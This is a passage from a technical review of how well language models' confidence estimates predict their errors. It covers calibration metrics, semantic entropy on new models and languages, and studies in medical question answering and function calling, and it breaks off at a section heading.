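Studies also disagree because they use different prompts. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) tested ten methods of measuring confidence on 11 models from five families. They rewrote the instruction in ten ways, for example by replacing "answer the question" with "provide an answer to the question", and compared confidence only where the answer kept its meaning. Stated confidence was very stable. On school science questions and on PopQA, its standard deviation across prompts averaged only one or two percentage points, compared with five to seven for P(True).

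This is consistent with the large prompt effects in earlier sections, which came from bigger changes, such as asking for reasoning or including example scores. Xia and colleagues also kept the request for a brief answer in every version. Their results suggest that small differences in wording are unlikely to explain why two studies disagree, but differences in format still could.

Stable confidence can also be uninformative, for example if a model always reports 95%. Xia and colleagues therefore measured whether confidence changed when the answer did. They sampled ten answers per question, grouped them by meaning and compared confidence in the most common answer with confidence in the least common one. Most of the methods barely distinguished between different answers to the same question. After subtracting the variation among equivalent answers, the difference in stated confidence was only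 three points on the science questions and seven on PopQA, compared with 17 to 25 points for P(True) and the probability of the whole answer.

A simulation in the same paper shows that ordinary scores can miss this problem. The simulated questions have chances of being answered correctly that are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One method reports each question's exact chance as its confidence, regardless of the answer given. Its ECE is 0.01 and its AUROC is 0.83, which is higher than most AUROCs for real models in earlier sections, yet it gives the same confidence to a right and a wrong answer to the same question. This supports the concern in the previous section that a good AUROC may reflect only how hard the questions are.

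Xia and colleagues also looked for improvement with model size, from 7 to 123 billion parameters. The trends in their new measures were mild and often differed between families and methods. Improvements in ECE, Brier score and AUROC were weaker than earlier studies had reported. They point out that those studies often used only one or two ways of measuring confidence, whereas their own results average over many. Calibration may therefore improve with size when confidence is measured by token probabilities, but not when it is measured another way on the same models.

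Their study excluded methods based on agreement among samples, so its results don't cover semantic entropy. It also used GPT-4o as both a tested model and the judge of correctness, the kind of overlap that Santilli and colleagues warn about.

### Hedging words with shifting meanings

Hedging words are also hard to score because a scorer has to decide how much confidence each phrase expresses. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) estimated this from the model's own responses rather than from human interpretations. For each phrase, such as "I think", they averaged the model's internal confidence in the sentences that contained it. They measured internal confidence as the share of newly sampled responses that did not contradict the sentence. A phrase could then have an unusual meaning for a model and still be useful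 if that meaning stayed the same.

One study of 13 models and 11 datasets found that a model's internal confidence when it used a phrase such as "probably" often varied between datasets. When the phrase's average confidence in one part of a dataset was used to predict internal confidence in another part, the mean error was between 0.08 and 0.16. When the average was applied to a different dataset, the error was between 0.12 and 0.29. For GPT-5, it rose from 0.11 to 0.26. In several models, the confidence behind a phrase fell on datasets where the model was less accurate, so "probably" signaled less confidence on hard questions than on easy ones.

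Qwen3 32B and Gemini 2.5 Flash consistently distinguished between hedging and not hedging, but much less consistently between one hedge and another. Liu and Cohan first counted the absence of any hedge as a phrase of its own, and the ranking of phrases then seemed to transfer better between datasets than their levels did. The average rank correlation between datasets was 0.88 for Qwen3 32B and 0.86 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. When they removed the no-hedge category, the correlations dropped to 0.27 and 0.39. The correlation for Qwen3 1.7B hardly changed.

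The paper reports that larger models in each family use hedges more consistently. This holds for Qwen3, whose error on a new dataset fell from 0.26 at 0.6 billion parameters to 0.13 at 32 billion, but not for OpenAI's models, since GPT-5 and the much smaller GPT-5 Nano both had an error of 0.26.

### Option order, bins and a borrowed ratio

Multiple-choice questions avoid the problem of judging free answers, but the order of the options can distort calibration scores. In TruthfulQA, the correct option always came first until Shen shuffled the options. A model that always chose the first option with 90% confidence would have had an ECE of 0.10 before the shuffling and 0.65 after it. The same flaw could make a whole family look well calibrated if its models all tended to choose the first option. Tian and colleagues asked for free answers, so the flaw cannot have affected their TruthfulQA results.

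Unreadable responses can also change which responses a score covers. Shen extracted a usable confidence from only 71.6% of the 1-billion-parameter Llama's responses in at least one set of questions, compared with more than 99% for the other ten models. Responses with a readable answer but no readable confidence counted toward accuracy but not ECE, so that model's accuracy and ECE cover different sets of responses.

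ECE also depends on how researchers draw the bins. Suppose a model gives 82% confidence to 50 answers, all of them right, and 88% to another 50, of which 35 are right. With ten bins of equal width, all 100 answers fall between 80% and 90%. Mean confidence and accuracy are both 85%, so the ECE is 0. With 20 bins, the two groups separate, and each has a gap of 18 points between confidence and accuracy, so the ECE is 0.18.

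Using more bins can make ECE less reliable, because bins with fewer answers show larger errors by chance. If a perfectly calibrated model gives 80% confidence to ten answers, the share that are right will typically differ from 80% by about 10 points. With 1,000 answers, the typical difference is about one point. A well-calibrated model can therefore have a substantial ECE on a small test.

Bins are especially hard to choose for verbal confidence. Cacioli cites a finding by Dai (2026) that more than 78% of stated confidences on a scale from 0 to 100 fell on three round numbers. Bins of equal width are then mostly empty, and a common value such as 90% may lie exactly on a boundary. Giving each bin the same number of answers arbitrarily separates answers with identical confidence.

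Cacioli's paper also contained a flaw in a measure borrowed from psychology. In a typical experiment, a person decides whether a faint signal was present and then rates their confidence. d′ measures how well they distinguish signal from no signal, and meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the same pattern of confidence ratings. A ratio of meta-d′ to d′ near 1 means the person's confidence ratings reflect nearly all the information behind their decisions.

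Open questions do not involve a choice between two alternatives, so an ordinary d′ cannot be calculated. The first version of the paper used the correctness of the answer in place of the signal and levels of token probability in place of the ratings. Both d′ and meta-d′ then came from the same table of correctness by confidence, which forced their ratio to be close to 1. That would have looked like excellent self-knowledge in any model. The remaining differences between models mostly reflected whether confidence varied more among right or wrong answers, which had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the ratio.

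Cacioli replaced the ratio with the share of uncertainty about correctness that confidence removes:

I(correct; confidence) / H(correct)

The new measure divides the information that confidence gives about correctness by the entropy of correctness. On TriviaQA, its values ranged from 0.15 for Gemma 2 to 0.30 for the Llama 3 base model. It ranked the four models in the same order as AUROC on both question sets, so it added nothing to the comparison between them. The order also matched the accuracy gained by keeping only the more confident half of the answers, which was 26 points for the Llama base model and 17 for Gemma. Two rankings of four models would match by chance one time in 24, so this is weak evidence that the measure predicts the benefit of deferral elsewhere.

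### Which disputed findings could be artefacts

Labelling errors could have exaggerated or hidden the advantage of semantic entropy over token probability in studies that used ROUGE-L, such as Kuhn and colleagues' work on OPT. In the table above, semantic entropy still leads for both models when a judge replaces ROUGE-L. With five examples in the prompt, however, perplexity was slightly ahead for Llama, at 0.784 against 0.773. Labelling errors therefore leave the size of the advantage uncertain and may explain why some studies find none.

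The harm from post-training is harder to dismiss as a scoring error. OpenAI's plots for GPT-4 and most of the tasks used by Zhang and colleagues had fixed options, where answer length does not matter, and they showed harm. Scoring could still have enlarged the harm reported on open questions. Chat models often write full sentences where base models copy the short style of the examples in the prompt, so a scorer that rejects long answers would make chat models look less accurate and more overconfident.

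Tao and colleagues and Cacioli's atlas both used multiple-choice questions, so a bias against long answers cannot explain why their rankings of subjects differ so much.

Binning could explain some of the disagreement about how model size affects calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found drops in ECE of less than 0.01 between sizes of Llama and Qwen3, and different bins might reverse these drops. But a different choice of bins could not produce the much larger fall in ECE in Shen's Qwen2.5 series, which came from rising accuracy.

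Liu and Cohan's results suggest another reading of Tao and colleagues' finding that hedging words are the best signal of errors. If models mainly distinguish hedging from not hedging, a scorer that recorded only whether a response contained any hedge might do nearly as well as one that assigned a percentage to each phrase. Tao and colleagues' judge could then rank answers well in many model families even if its percentages had no stable meaning.

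## Semantic entropy tested on new models, tasks and languages

Semantic entropy did fairly well in the scoring audits, since it still ranked answers best on average when a judge model replaced word overlap. But it assumes that a model's wrong answers vary from sample to sample, that its right answers do not, and that software can tell when two answers mean the same thing. Tests on newer models, longer answers and other languages show how often each assumption fails.

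### Results on newer models and question sets

Three studies report AUROCs for semantic entropy on recent models or new questions. *Beyond Semantic Equivalence* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2027) uses four of the five question sets from the 2024 study by Farquhar and colleagues. *Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) adds Chinese SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions in Chinese. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues, 2026) tests models on questions about a place's capital, country or official language. The table gives that study's English results for these questions.

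| Model | Question sets | AUROC of semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B Instruct | TriviaQA, SQuAD, BioASQ (biomedicine), Natural Questions | 0.82, 0.67, 0.68, 0.68 |
| Qwen3 8B | TriviaQA, Chinese SimpleQA | 0.70, 0.72 |
| ERNIE 21B (Baidu) | TriviaQA, Chinese SimpleQA | 0.75, 0.77 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | Capitals, countries, official languages | 0.67, 0.76, 0.71 |
| Llama 8B Instruct | Capitals, countries, official languages | 0.74, 0.82, 0.73 |
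| Mistral 24B Instruct | Capitals, countries, official languages | 0.71, 0.79, 0.63 |
| Llama 70B Instruct | Capitals, countries, official languages | 0.71, 0.70, 0.64 |

All 20 results are better than chance, so the basic finding that disagreement signals error has transferred to new developers, model sizes and questions. The AUROC also hardly changed when Datta and colleagues drew 10, 15 and 20 answers per question from three of the models they tested.

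The scores have not transferred as well. The mean of the 20 results is 0.72, compared with 0.79 in the 2024 study. Differences in the prompts, the sampling or the judge of correctness must explain part of the drop, because Falcon 7B Instruct was in both studies and its scores fell too. Its mean over the four question sets is 0.71 in Dong and colleagues' results, while every family and size averaged at least 0.78 in 2024. The 2024 averages also included a fifth set, on simple mathematics, but even a perfect score on it could not have raised an average of 0.71 to 0.78.

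Semantic entropy's lead over entropy computed on strings is also smaller here. For Falcon, it was ahead by 0.04 on TriviaQA and 0.06 on SQuAD, about level on BioASQ, and behind by 0.02 on Natural Questions. Each figure has a margin of error of about 0.05.

### Wrong answers that do not vary

Ma, Pan and colleagues measured how often unanimous answers, which have a semantic entropy of zero, were wrong.

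| Model | Question set | Unanimous answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | Chinese SimpleQA | 44% |
| Qwen3 8B | TriviaQA | 25% |
| ERNIE 21B | Chinese SimpleQA | 23% |
| ERNIE 21B | TriviaQA | 14% |

Even the strictest deferral rule based on semantic entropy, which accepts an answer only if all the samples agree, would leave 44% of the accepted answers wrong with Qwen3 on the Chinese questions. The rule would accept wrong answers about three times as often there as with ERNIE on TriviaQA, so a deployer cannot assume that an error rate measured on one model and question set will hold for another.

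Some unanimous errors occur because too few answers are sampled. If a model gives the same wrong answer 80% of the time, five samples will all contain it in 33% of cases, and ten samples in 11%. More samples do not help when the model gives the wrong answer every time. Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers may make such cases more common, since it pushes a model towards a single response.

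Ma, Pan and colleagues propose using information that probabilities leave out. A model computes a raw score, or logit, for each possible next token, then converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one. Two tokens with logits of 10 and 8 get probabilities of 88% and 12%, and so do two tokens with logits of 2 and 0. The researchers suggest that higher logits indicate more familiar material. Their measure, semantic energy, averages the negative logits of the tokens in each answer, then sums these averages within each group of equivalent answers.

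When all the sampled answers to a question agreed, semantic energy reached an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.67, while semantic entropy's is exactly 0.5 in such cases. Over all questions, semantic energy's AUROC was 0.03 to 0.06 higher than semantic entropy's. However, adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities and therefore the training loss unchanged, so training does not directly determine how high the logits are. Ma, Pan and colleagues acknowledge that logits behave like a measure of confidence only because of how developers initialise and regularise networks. A threshold on semantic energy might therefore transfer poorly to a model trained differently.

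They also tested Qwen3 8B on the Chinese questions with its reasoning mode on. They discarded the reasoning and grouped only the final responses. Semantic energy again did better than semantic entropy. Müller and colleagues had found that agreement among long answers was well calibrated in reasoning models. Neither result shows how often reasoning makes a model give the same wrong answer in every sample.

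A model can also repeat a wrong answer when it is able to give the right one. In *HACK* (2025), Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues found questions that a model answered correctly in all six attempts, then changed the prompt. Llama 3.1 8B had named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but after an instruction to be truthful it named the Arctic fox. Across three base models and four styles of prompt, such changes produced errors on 4% to 14% of the questions the models had answered correctly before.

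The researchers then counted how many of these errors the models made with high certainty. They set the threshold for high certainty to separate errors from right answers as well as possible, so a "certain" error could have entropy above zero. The table shows the shares when they used semantic entropy to measure certainty.

| Model | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B (base) | 11% | 20% |
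| Mistral 7B Instruct | 23% | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 15% | 20% |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 21% | 24% |

The base Mistral model's share on Natural Questions was 40% by token probability, twice its share by semantic entropy. Instruction tuning reversed that order, with 29% by token probability and 31% by semantic entropy. So post-training can change which measure misses fewer of these errors, even within one model family.

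These shares cover only errors on questions the model could answer, and such errors were uncommon. The base Mistral model made them on about 5% of the TriviaQA questions it could answer and 9% of the Natural Questions ones. Confident errors therefore affected roughly 0.6% and 2% of those questions, respectively.

The affected questions varied by model. Among questions that two models both knew, at most 16% of the errors were common to both. Confident errors also recurred across prompts more often than chance would predict, so they are not just noise. By design, the model had answered each of these questions correctly under another prompt, so sampling answers with several differently worded prompts could reveal disagreement that repeated sampling with one prompt misses. This would not detect a misconception that the model repeats however the question is worded.

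### Several right answers, and answers within answers

Samples can disagree for reasons other than doubt. If a model is asked to name a river in Germany and answers the Rhine, the Elbe and the Danube equally often, every answer is right, but the semantic entropy is ln 3 = 1.10. It would be the same if the model were unsure which of those rivers flows through Vienna and gave each equally often. A model that can give several right answers can even look less certain than one that can give only one. A test set with many such questions would lower the method's AUROC without any change in the model.

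Answers can also differ only in how specific they are. "In the 1920s" implies "in the early 20th century", but not the reverse, so semantic entropy counts them as different answers. Dong and colleagues found at least one such pair in 64% of TriviaQA questions and 93% of SQuAD questions, averaged over eight models. The TriviaQA rate was 39% for Llama 2 13B Chat and 90% for Falcon 7B Instruct, so this weakness affects some model families much more than others.

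Their alternative, logical graph uncertainty, passes the probability of each general answer on to the more specific answers that imply it. It then computes the entropy H over the most specific answers and increases it if they contradict each other:

uncertainty = (1 + share of pairs that contradict) · H

Suppose three of ten samples say "1926", four say "the 1920s" and three say "the early 20th century". Semantic entropy is 1.09, but the new measure is 0 because all the answers are compatible with 1926. If the samples instead split in the same proportions among 1920, 1926 and 1929, semantic entropy is still 1.09, but the new measure is 2.18.

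For Falcon, this raised AUROC on all four question sets, by 0.025 on TriviaQA and by up to 0.07 on Natural Questions. The gains tended to be larger where one-way implications were more common (correlation 0.57). In Dong and colleagues' table, the measure has a higher calibration error than semantic entropy on TriviaQA (0.151 against 0.087), although they state that it never underperforms semantic entropy.

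The measure can also miss real uncertainty. If nine samples are "the 1920s" and one is "1926", the measure is again 0, even though the model gave a specific year only once. Nor does it solve the problem of the German rivers. None of those answers implies another, so they stay separate and the measure is at least as high as semantic entropy. Dong and colleagues explicitly exclude uncertainty caused by ambiguous questions.

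Both measures depend on a small entailment model, DeBERTa, to decide whether one statement implies another. Dong and colleagues checked whether its judgements were consistent. When it judged that A implied B and B implied C, it also judged that A implied C 97.0% of the time. When it judged that A contradicted B, it also judged that B contradicted A 92.8% of the time. These checks cannot show that the judgements are correct, because a model that made the same mistake every time would pass them.

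### Longer answers

The more detail an answer contains, the less likely another sample is to match it exactly. In *Beyond Semantic Entropy*, Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman (2025) found that newer models give longer answers to the same kinds of question. On five question sets, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 4.1 words per answer and Phi-3 mini 4.9, compared with 2.3 for Llama 2 7B. For Llama 3.1 8B on SQuAD, answer length and the number of groups had a rank correlation of 0.83. Question difficulty may explain some of this correlation, since a model may give longer and more varied answers when it is unsure.

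In the extreme case, each of ten samples forms its own group. Discrete semantic entropy is then the same for every question and cannot rank the answers, and the version that uses token probabilities becomes entropy over strings.

Nguyen and colleagues replace the groups with a graded measure of how similar each answer is to the others. Their measure had a higher average AUROC than semantic entropy for both newer models on the five question sets. On SQuAD, the advantage was largest for questions whose answers fell into many groups. The measure also did better on summarisation and translation with Phi-3 mini. The ranking of methods on short answers did not carry over to these longer texts, where simple word overlap between samples was the second-best of the methods that use only the sampled text, although it had done much worse on questions.

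### Errors that follow other errors

In a response of several sentences, one invented detail can lead to others. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) studied this in eleven Qwen3, OLMo and Llama models. Claude split the responses into claims and judged whether evidence supported each one, using web search for two of the three sets of prompts. In Qwen3 8B's responses to open-ended prompts, a claim was unsupported 50% of the time after an unsupported claim and 29% after a supported one. These figures exclude responses whose claims were all supported or all unsupported, which reduces the effect of easy and hard topics but may not remove it.

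Chakrabarti then examined runs of consecutive unsupported claims from four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower on the later claims in a run than on the first, and the later claims were nearly four times as numerous. The proposed explanation is that once a model has written an invented detail, it conditions on it, so its uncertainty about the next words falls again, although a larger model would still assign the text a low probability. In these four models, the spike in next-token entropy halved in less than one token, while the spike in disagreement with a larger Qwen3 model took about three to five tokens to halve.

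To test this explanation, Chakrabarti used larger models to adjust the next-token probabilities of smaller ones at points of strong disagreement. The adjustment reduced how much the disagreement varied between possible tokens but kept its average the same. The rate of unsupported claims in the rest of the response fell from 35% to 13% in Qwen3 8B, and relative reductions across six models ranged from 35% to 74%. These figures come from the best of several settings, chosen after the results were known, and the method requires running a better model alongside the smaller one.

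The lower semantic entropy may simply result from how Chakrabarti measured it. Chakrabarti sampled 25 new responses to the original prompt and classified each as supporting, contradicting or not addressing the claim. Entropy over these three classes is low if almost none of the responses address the claim. Follow-on claims often elaborate on an invented detail, so other responses may rarely address them. Farquhar and colleagues avoided this problem in their test on biographies by writing questions about each claim and sampling answers to those questions. Chakrabarti also did not report an AUROC, which would show whether the method still ranks unsupported claims above supported ones. It could if supported claims late in a response also have lower entropy.

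The paper's title calls larger models less reliable, based on the relative increase in the share of unsupported claims from the start to the end of a response. For the same increase in percentage points, the relative increase is larger when the starting share is smaller. The table converts the Qwen3 results on LongFact++, the open-ended prompts, into percentage points.

| Qwen3 model | Unsupported at start | At end | Rise in points | Relative rise | Supported overall |
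|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 63.0% | 71.8% | 8.8 | 14% | 37% |
| 1.7B | 38.3% | 56.9% | 18.6 | 49% | 52% |
| 4B | 26.5% | 49.4% | 22.9 | 87% | 59% |
| 8B | 21.2% | 41.7% | 20.5 | 97% | 65% |
| 14B | 18.7% | 34.1% | 15.4 | 82% | 69% |
| 32B | 11.1% | 28.1% | 17.0 | 153% | 75% |

The relative rise is largest in the 32-billion-parameter model, but the rise in points is largest in the 4-billion-parameter model. The largest model makes fewer unsupported claims at the end of its responses than the 1.7-billion-parameter model makes at the start.

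The other two tests are less favourable to large models. On biographies and on topics from real chatbot conversations, the rise in unsupported claims over a response was largest at 32 billion parameters, at about 32 and 40 points. The smallest model had little room to get worse, since 97% and 89% of its claims were unsupported from the start. A simpler linear fit to the biographies put the largest rise at 4 billion parameters (24 points, against 22 at 32 billion). On both tests, the overall share of supported claims increased with model size up to 14 billion parameters, then fell slightly at 32 billion. In OLMo, the rise on biographies shrank from about 28 points at 7 billion parameters to 7 points at 32 billion. Responses in all three families tend to become less accurate as they go on, but the evidence does not show that larger models are less reliable overall.

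### Other languages

Semantic entropy worked about as well in Chinese as in English for Qwen3 and ERNIE, two families from Chinese developers. Datta and colleagues tested languages with less training text. They translated their questions about places into German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu, and took science and humanities questions from a multilingual version of MMLU, which lacks Urdu. The table gives averages over four Mistral and Llama models.

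| Questions | Measure | English | German | Hindi | Bengali | Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | Accuracy | 77% | 64% | 32% | 28% | 26% |
| Capitals | AUROC | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Countries | Accuracy | 78% | 51% | 34% | 28% | 27% |
| Countries | AUROC | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Official languages | Accuracy | 81% | 74% | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Official languages | AUROC | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
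| Science | Accuracy | 61% | 54% | 42% | 42% | – |
| Science | AUROC | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.56 | – |

Datta and colleagues conclude that error detection degrades much less than accuracy. That is clearly true for questions about official languages, where accuracy halved and AUROC hardly changed. For questions about capitals, it depends on how the two declines are measured. From English to Urdu, accuracy fell by 51 points and semantic entropy's AUROC by only 12. But an AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and measured from that baseline, semantic entropy lost 57% of its advantage, close to the 66% relative fall in accuracy.

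Labelling errors may explain part of the loss on capitals. The researchers marked an answer right if it contained the reference answer, which penalises alternative spellings of place names. In a manual check, this rule was correct for 90% of answers about capitals in English but 80% to 82% in the other languages. For answers about countries, the rule was about as accurate in Hindi, Bengali and Urdu as in English, yet AUROC still fell from 0.77 to 0.70, so labelling errors are unlikely to explain the whole decline.

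Results also varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. On questions about capitals asked in Urdu, Mistral 7B's AUROC was 0.53, close to guessing, while Llama 70B's was 0.69, almost the same as in English. On questions about official languages, Llama 70B's AUROC was higher in Urdu (0.75) than in English (0.64). One possible reason is that a strong model's few errors in English are often confident misconceptions, while in Urdu it guesses more, and semantic entropy detects guesses well.

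Datta and colleagues also grouped answers differently, using the similarity of numerical representations from a multilingual model instead of an entailment model, with a cut-off that native speakers had helped to choose. Their results therefore do not show whether the original method, with its English entailment model, would work in these languages. Classifiers trained on the models' internal states did better than semantic entropy, with an average AUROC of 0.70 for capitals in Urdu, but they needed labelled answers in each language.

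## Studies in medicine and tool use

Most tests so far used general-knowledge or school questions. Developers also offer models for medical advice and as agents, which carry out tasks by calling software tools. Errors in these uses can lead to a wrong prescription or an irreversible payment, so it matters whether the general findings hold there too.

### Medical questions

Four studies measured models' confidence in different ways. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) compared stated confidence with the probability of the answer letter. In *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025), models divided 100% among the options. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*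 (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026), each model could explain its answer before a second prompt asked for a score. In *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* (Shin, Park and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o wrote questions that patients might ask about 200 real radiology reports, and the study used no exam questions.

| Study | Models | Questions | Confidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bentegeac and colleagues | 9, from Phi-3 Mini to GPT-4o | 2,522 from the US licensing exam | A number from 0 to 100; letter probability | AUROC 0.51–0.70 for the number, 0.71–0.87 for the probability |
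| Omar and colleagues | 12, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 655 in five specialties, in three wordings each (1,965) | A percentage for each option | At most 6 points higher for right answers than for wrong ones |
| Boie and colleagues | GPT-5 in three sizes, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2,000 exam questions, 100 in each of 20 specialties | A number from 0 to 100 | ECE 0.060–0.127 |
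| Shin and colleagues | GPT-4o mini, Grok 4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2,000 simulated patient questions, with and without patient details | A score from 1 to 10 | Correlation with answer quality at most 0.124 |

In medical studies, models also state high confidence that clusters around a few values. In Bentegeac and colleagues' study, the models typically stated 90% to 100%, in multiples of five. In the radiology study, Grok gave 69% of its answers a confidence score of 10, and GPT-4o mini gave 84% of its answers a 9. The clustering was even more extreme in *Zero-shot multimodal large language models underperform a domain-trained CNN baseline*, a study of children's wrist X-rays, where Gemini 1.5 Pro stated 90% confidence for 99.4% of the images.

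Omar and colleagues' results are a partial exception. GPT-4o answered 74% of their questions correctly with a mean confidence of 63%, so it was underconfident. The prompt required a percentage for every option, which may have reduced overconfidence, as considering alternatives did in Tian and colleagues' tests. But the same prompt left GPT-4 overconfident, with 84% confidence and 66% accuracy.

The main result that Omar and colleagues report is a correlation of −0.40 between a model's accuracy and its mean confidence when right, meaning that weaker models tended to be more confident. This compares models with one another and says nothing about how well confidence ranks the answers of any one model. Suppose model A is right 80% of the time and averages 60% confidence, while model B is right 50% of the time and averages 90%. The correlation across the two is −1 whether each model's confidence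 separates its right and wrong answers perfectly or not at all. (The reported p-value of 0.001 also seems to count each model once per specialty. Among only 12 models, a correlation of −0.40 could easily be chance.)

For deferral, it is more useful to compare each model's confidence when it was right with its confidence when it was wrong. GPT-4o's confidence averaged 64.4% when it was right and 59.0% when it was wrong. If its scores are roughly normally distributed, that difference and the spread of the scores imply an AUROC of about 0.60. Qwen2 7B was slightly more confident when it was wrong.

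The probability a model assigned to its answer letter predicted correctness better than its stated confidence in all nine models Bentegeac and colleagues tested, with a mean AUROC of 0.77 against 0.58. It was also the better predictor on exams from India, China, Taiwan and France, though on the mainland Chinese exam its AUROC was only 0.56 for Phi-3 Mini and 0.59 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The models had to answer without reasoning first, so the advantage may not extend to reasoning models. If a model first writes out an argument for option C, the probability of the letter C will probably be close to 1 whether or not the argument is sound. The study did not include Claude or Gemini models because their developers did not provide token probabilities at the time.

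The advantage was also larger for discrimination than for calibration. GPT-4o's letter probability had an AUROC of 0.87, but its Brier score of 0.09 was barely better than the 0.10 from assigning every answer a probability of 89%, the model's accuracy.

The AUROC of stated confidence rose across generations of GPT models, from 0.52 for GPT-3.5 to 0.61 for GPT-4 and 0.70 for GPT-4o. Size within a family mattered less. AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.58 between the two Llama models and fell from 0.60 to 0.56 between the two Gemma models. Boie and colleagues found that GPT-4o was right 85.7% of the time with an ECE of 0.127, while the newer GPT-5 nano was right 84.6% of the time with an ECE of 0.092. Higher accuracy cannot explain the lower ECE. However, Boie and colleagues reported no AUROC, so discrimination may not have improved.

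Mean ECE also ranged from 0.041 for questions about skin to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine. These specialties had the highest and lowest accuracy, respectively, as one would expect if confidence hardly changes with difficulty. A model that is right 95% of the time and always states 85% confidence has an ECE of 0.10, so that value does not imply at least one confidently wrong recommendation in ten, as Boie and colleagues interpret it to.

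In the radiology study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's low confidence was a useful warning of serious errors, despite the study's low correlations. Shin and colleagues stress that most clinically serious errors came with a confidence of at least 8, including 16 of Claude's 26. But their error rates imply that about 97% of all Claude's answers had a confidence that high, so the remaining 3% or so contained 10 of the 26 serious errors. Sending those answers to a radiologist would be worthwhile and take little work, although it would miss most of the serious errors. Grok made only seven serious errors, all with high confidence.

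### What exam questions leave out

*Large language models in healthcare*, a review of the field, found that only a minority of studies reported calibration. It also warned that exam scores are weak evidence of performance on incomplete, noisy or contradictory clinical data. An exam question normally contains everything needed to answer it, and its author has ensured that one option is right.

*Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 100 questions that break the usual clinical patterns. In one, a patient takes a blood thinner, which usually suggests a brain bleed, but the patient has no brain. In 53 of the questions, one option was to seek more information. Five physicians averaged 66%, while the best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 52%. The researchers measured confidence by how often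 a model's answers agreed over 15 runs, changing the patient's age by a few days each time. The leading models were overconfident, and their Brier scores were much worse than on standard clinical questions. The models date from around the end of 2024, so newer ones may do better.

Exams also have a different mix of cases from a clinic. In Bentegeac and colleagues' study, the best threshold for GPT-4o's letter probability would accept 79% of the model's right answers and 13% of its wrong ones. At 89% accuracy, about 2% of the accepted answers would be wrong. If a clinic's harder cases lowered accuracy to 60%, about 10% would be wrong, even if the threshold still accepted the same shares of right and wrong answers. Those shares could also change, because thresholds often fit new tasks poorly.

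None of the four studies in the table measured what a clinician or patient does with a confidence score. Boie and colleagues cite evidence that expressions of uncertainty make people rely less on a model's answers. That helps if the model expresses uncertainty mainly when it is wrong, but if it does so about equally often when it is right, people may just trust it less overall.

### Function calling

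In function calling, a developer gives a model a list of functions, and the model replies with a call that software can execute, such as a bank transfer with an amount and a recipient. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (Ye, Aichberger and colleagues, 2026) tested whether confidence can identify wrong calls before they run. The study ran eight open models, with 0.5 to 12 billion parameters, on 1,000 requests that the available functions could satisfy.

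Software checks whether a call is correct by converting it into a syntax tree, which records the functions called and the value of each argument, and comparing the tree with a reference. The order of named arguments does not matter. Comparing trees avoids the problems of scoring free text by word overlap. Ye and colleagues excluded about 3% of calls because the software could not parse them, which meant they would never run.

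The table gives mean AUROC over the eight models. The last column adds requests that no available function could satisfy.

| Measure | Satisfiable requests | With unsatisfiable requests added |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the whole call | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Semantic entropy, grouped by syntax tree | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Semantic entropy, grouped by identical text | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| P(True) | 0.68 | 0.71 |
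| Length of the call | 0.61 | 0.49 |

In tool use, semantic entropy loses the advantage it usually has in question answering, partly because it is hard to decide which tool calls are equivalent. In a test on one model, grouping calls with the entailment method used for ordinary sentences gave an AUROC of 0.60, compared with 0.75 for grouping identical text.

The other problem is that the samples vary too little. The strict format leaves a model few choices, so its average token probability was 0.97, compared with 0.71 on Natural Questions. If a model gives one call a probability of 95% and another 99.9%, those probabilities are enough to rank the two calls. But ten samples for the first request will all agree 60% of the time, and semantic entropy is then zero, as it almost always is for the second. Sampling at a higher temperature or drawing 30 samples made semantic entropy perform as well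 as the probability of the whole call on satisfiable requests, but took much more computation. Even at the default settings, the difference between the two measures on these requests was not statistically significant.

A model should make no call when no available function can do the job. A correct refusal leaves no call to score, so Ye and colleagues kept only the requests where a model made a call anyway. Of the 240 requests that no function could satisfy, this left 37 for Qwen3 4B and 215 for the smallest Qwen2.5 model. The test measures whether confidence flags calls that a model should not have made, but not whether the model refuses when it should. When the researchers combined these requests with the simplest satisfiable ones, the probability of the whole call beat semantic entropy in all eight models. Declining the 30% of calls with the least certain key tokens raised accuracy from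 75% to 85%.

Good discrimination again did not guarantee calibration. The probability of the whole call was too low on average, and the average token probability was far too high. The lowest token probability in the call was the best calibrated measure tested. Ye and colleagues did not ask the models to state a percentage, and they tested no frontier models.

### Confidence over many steps

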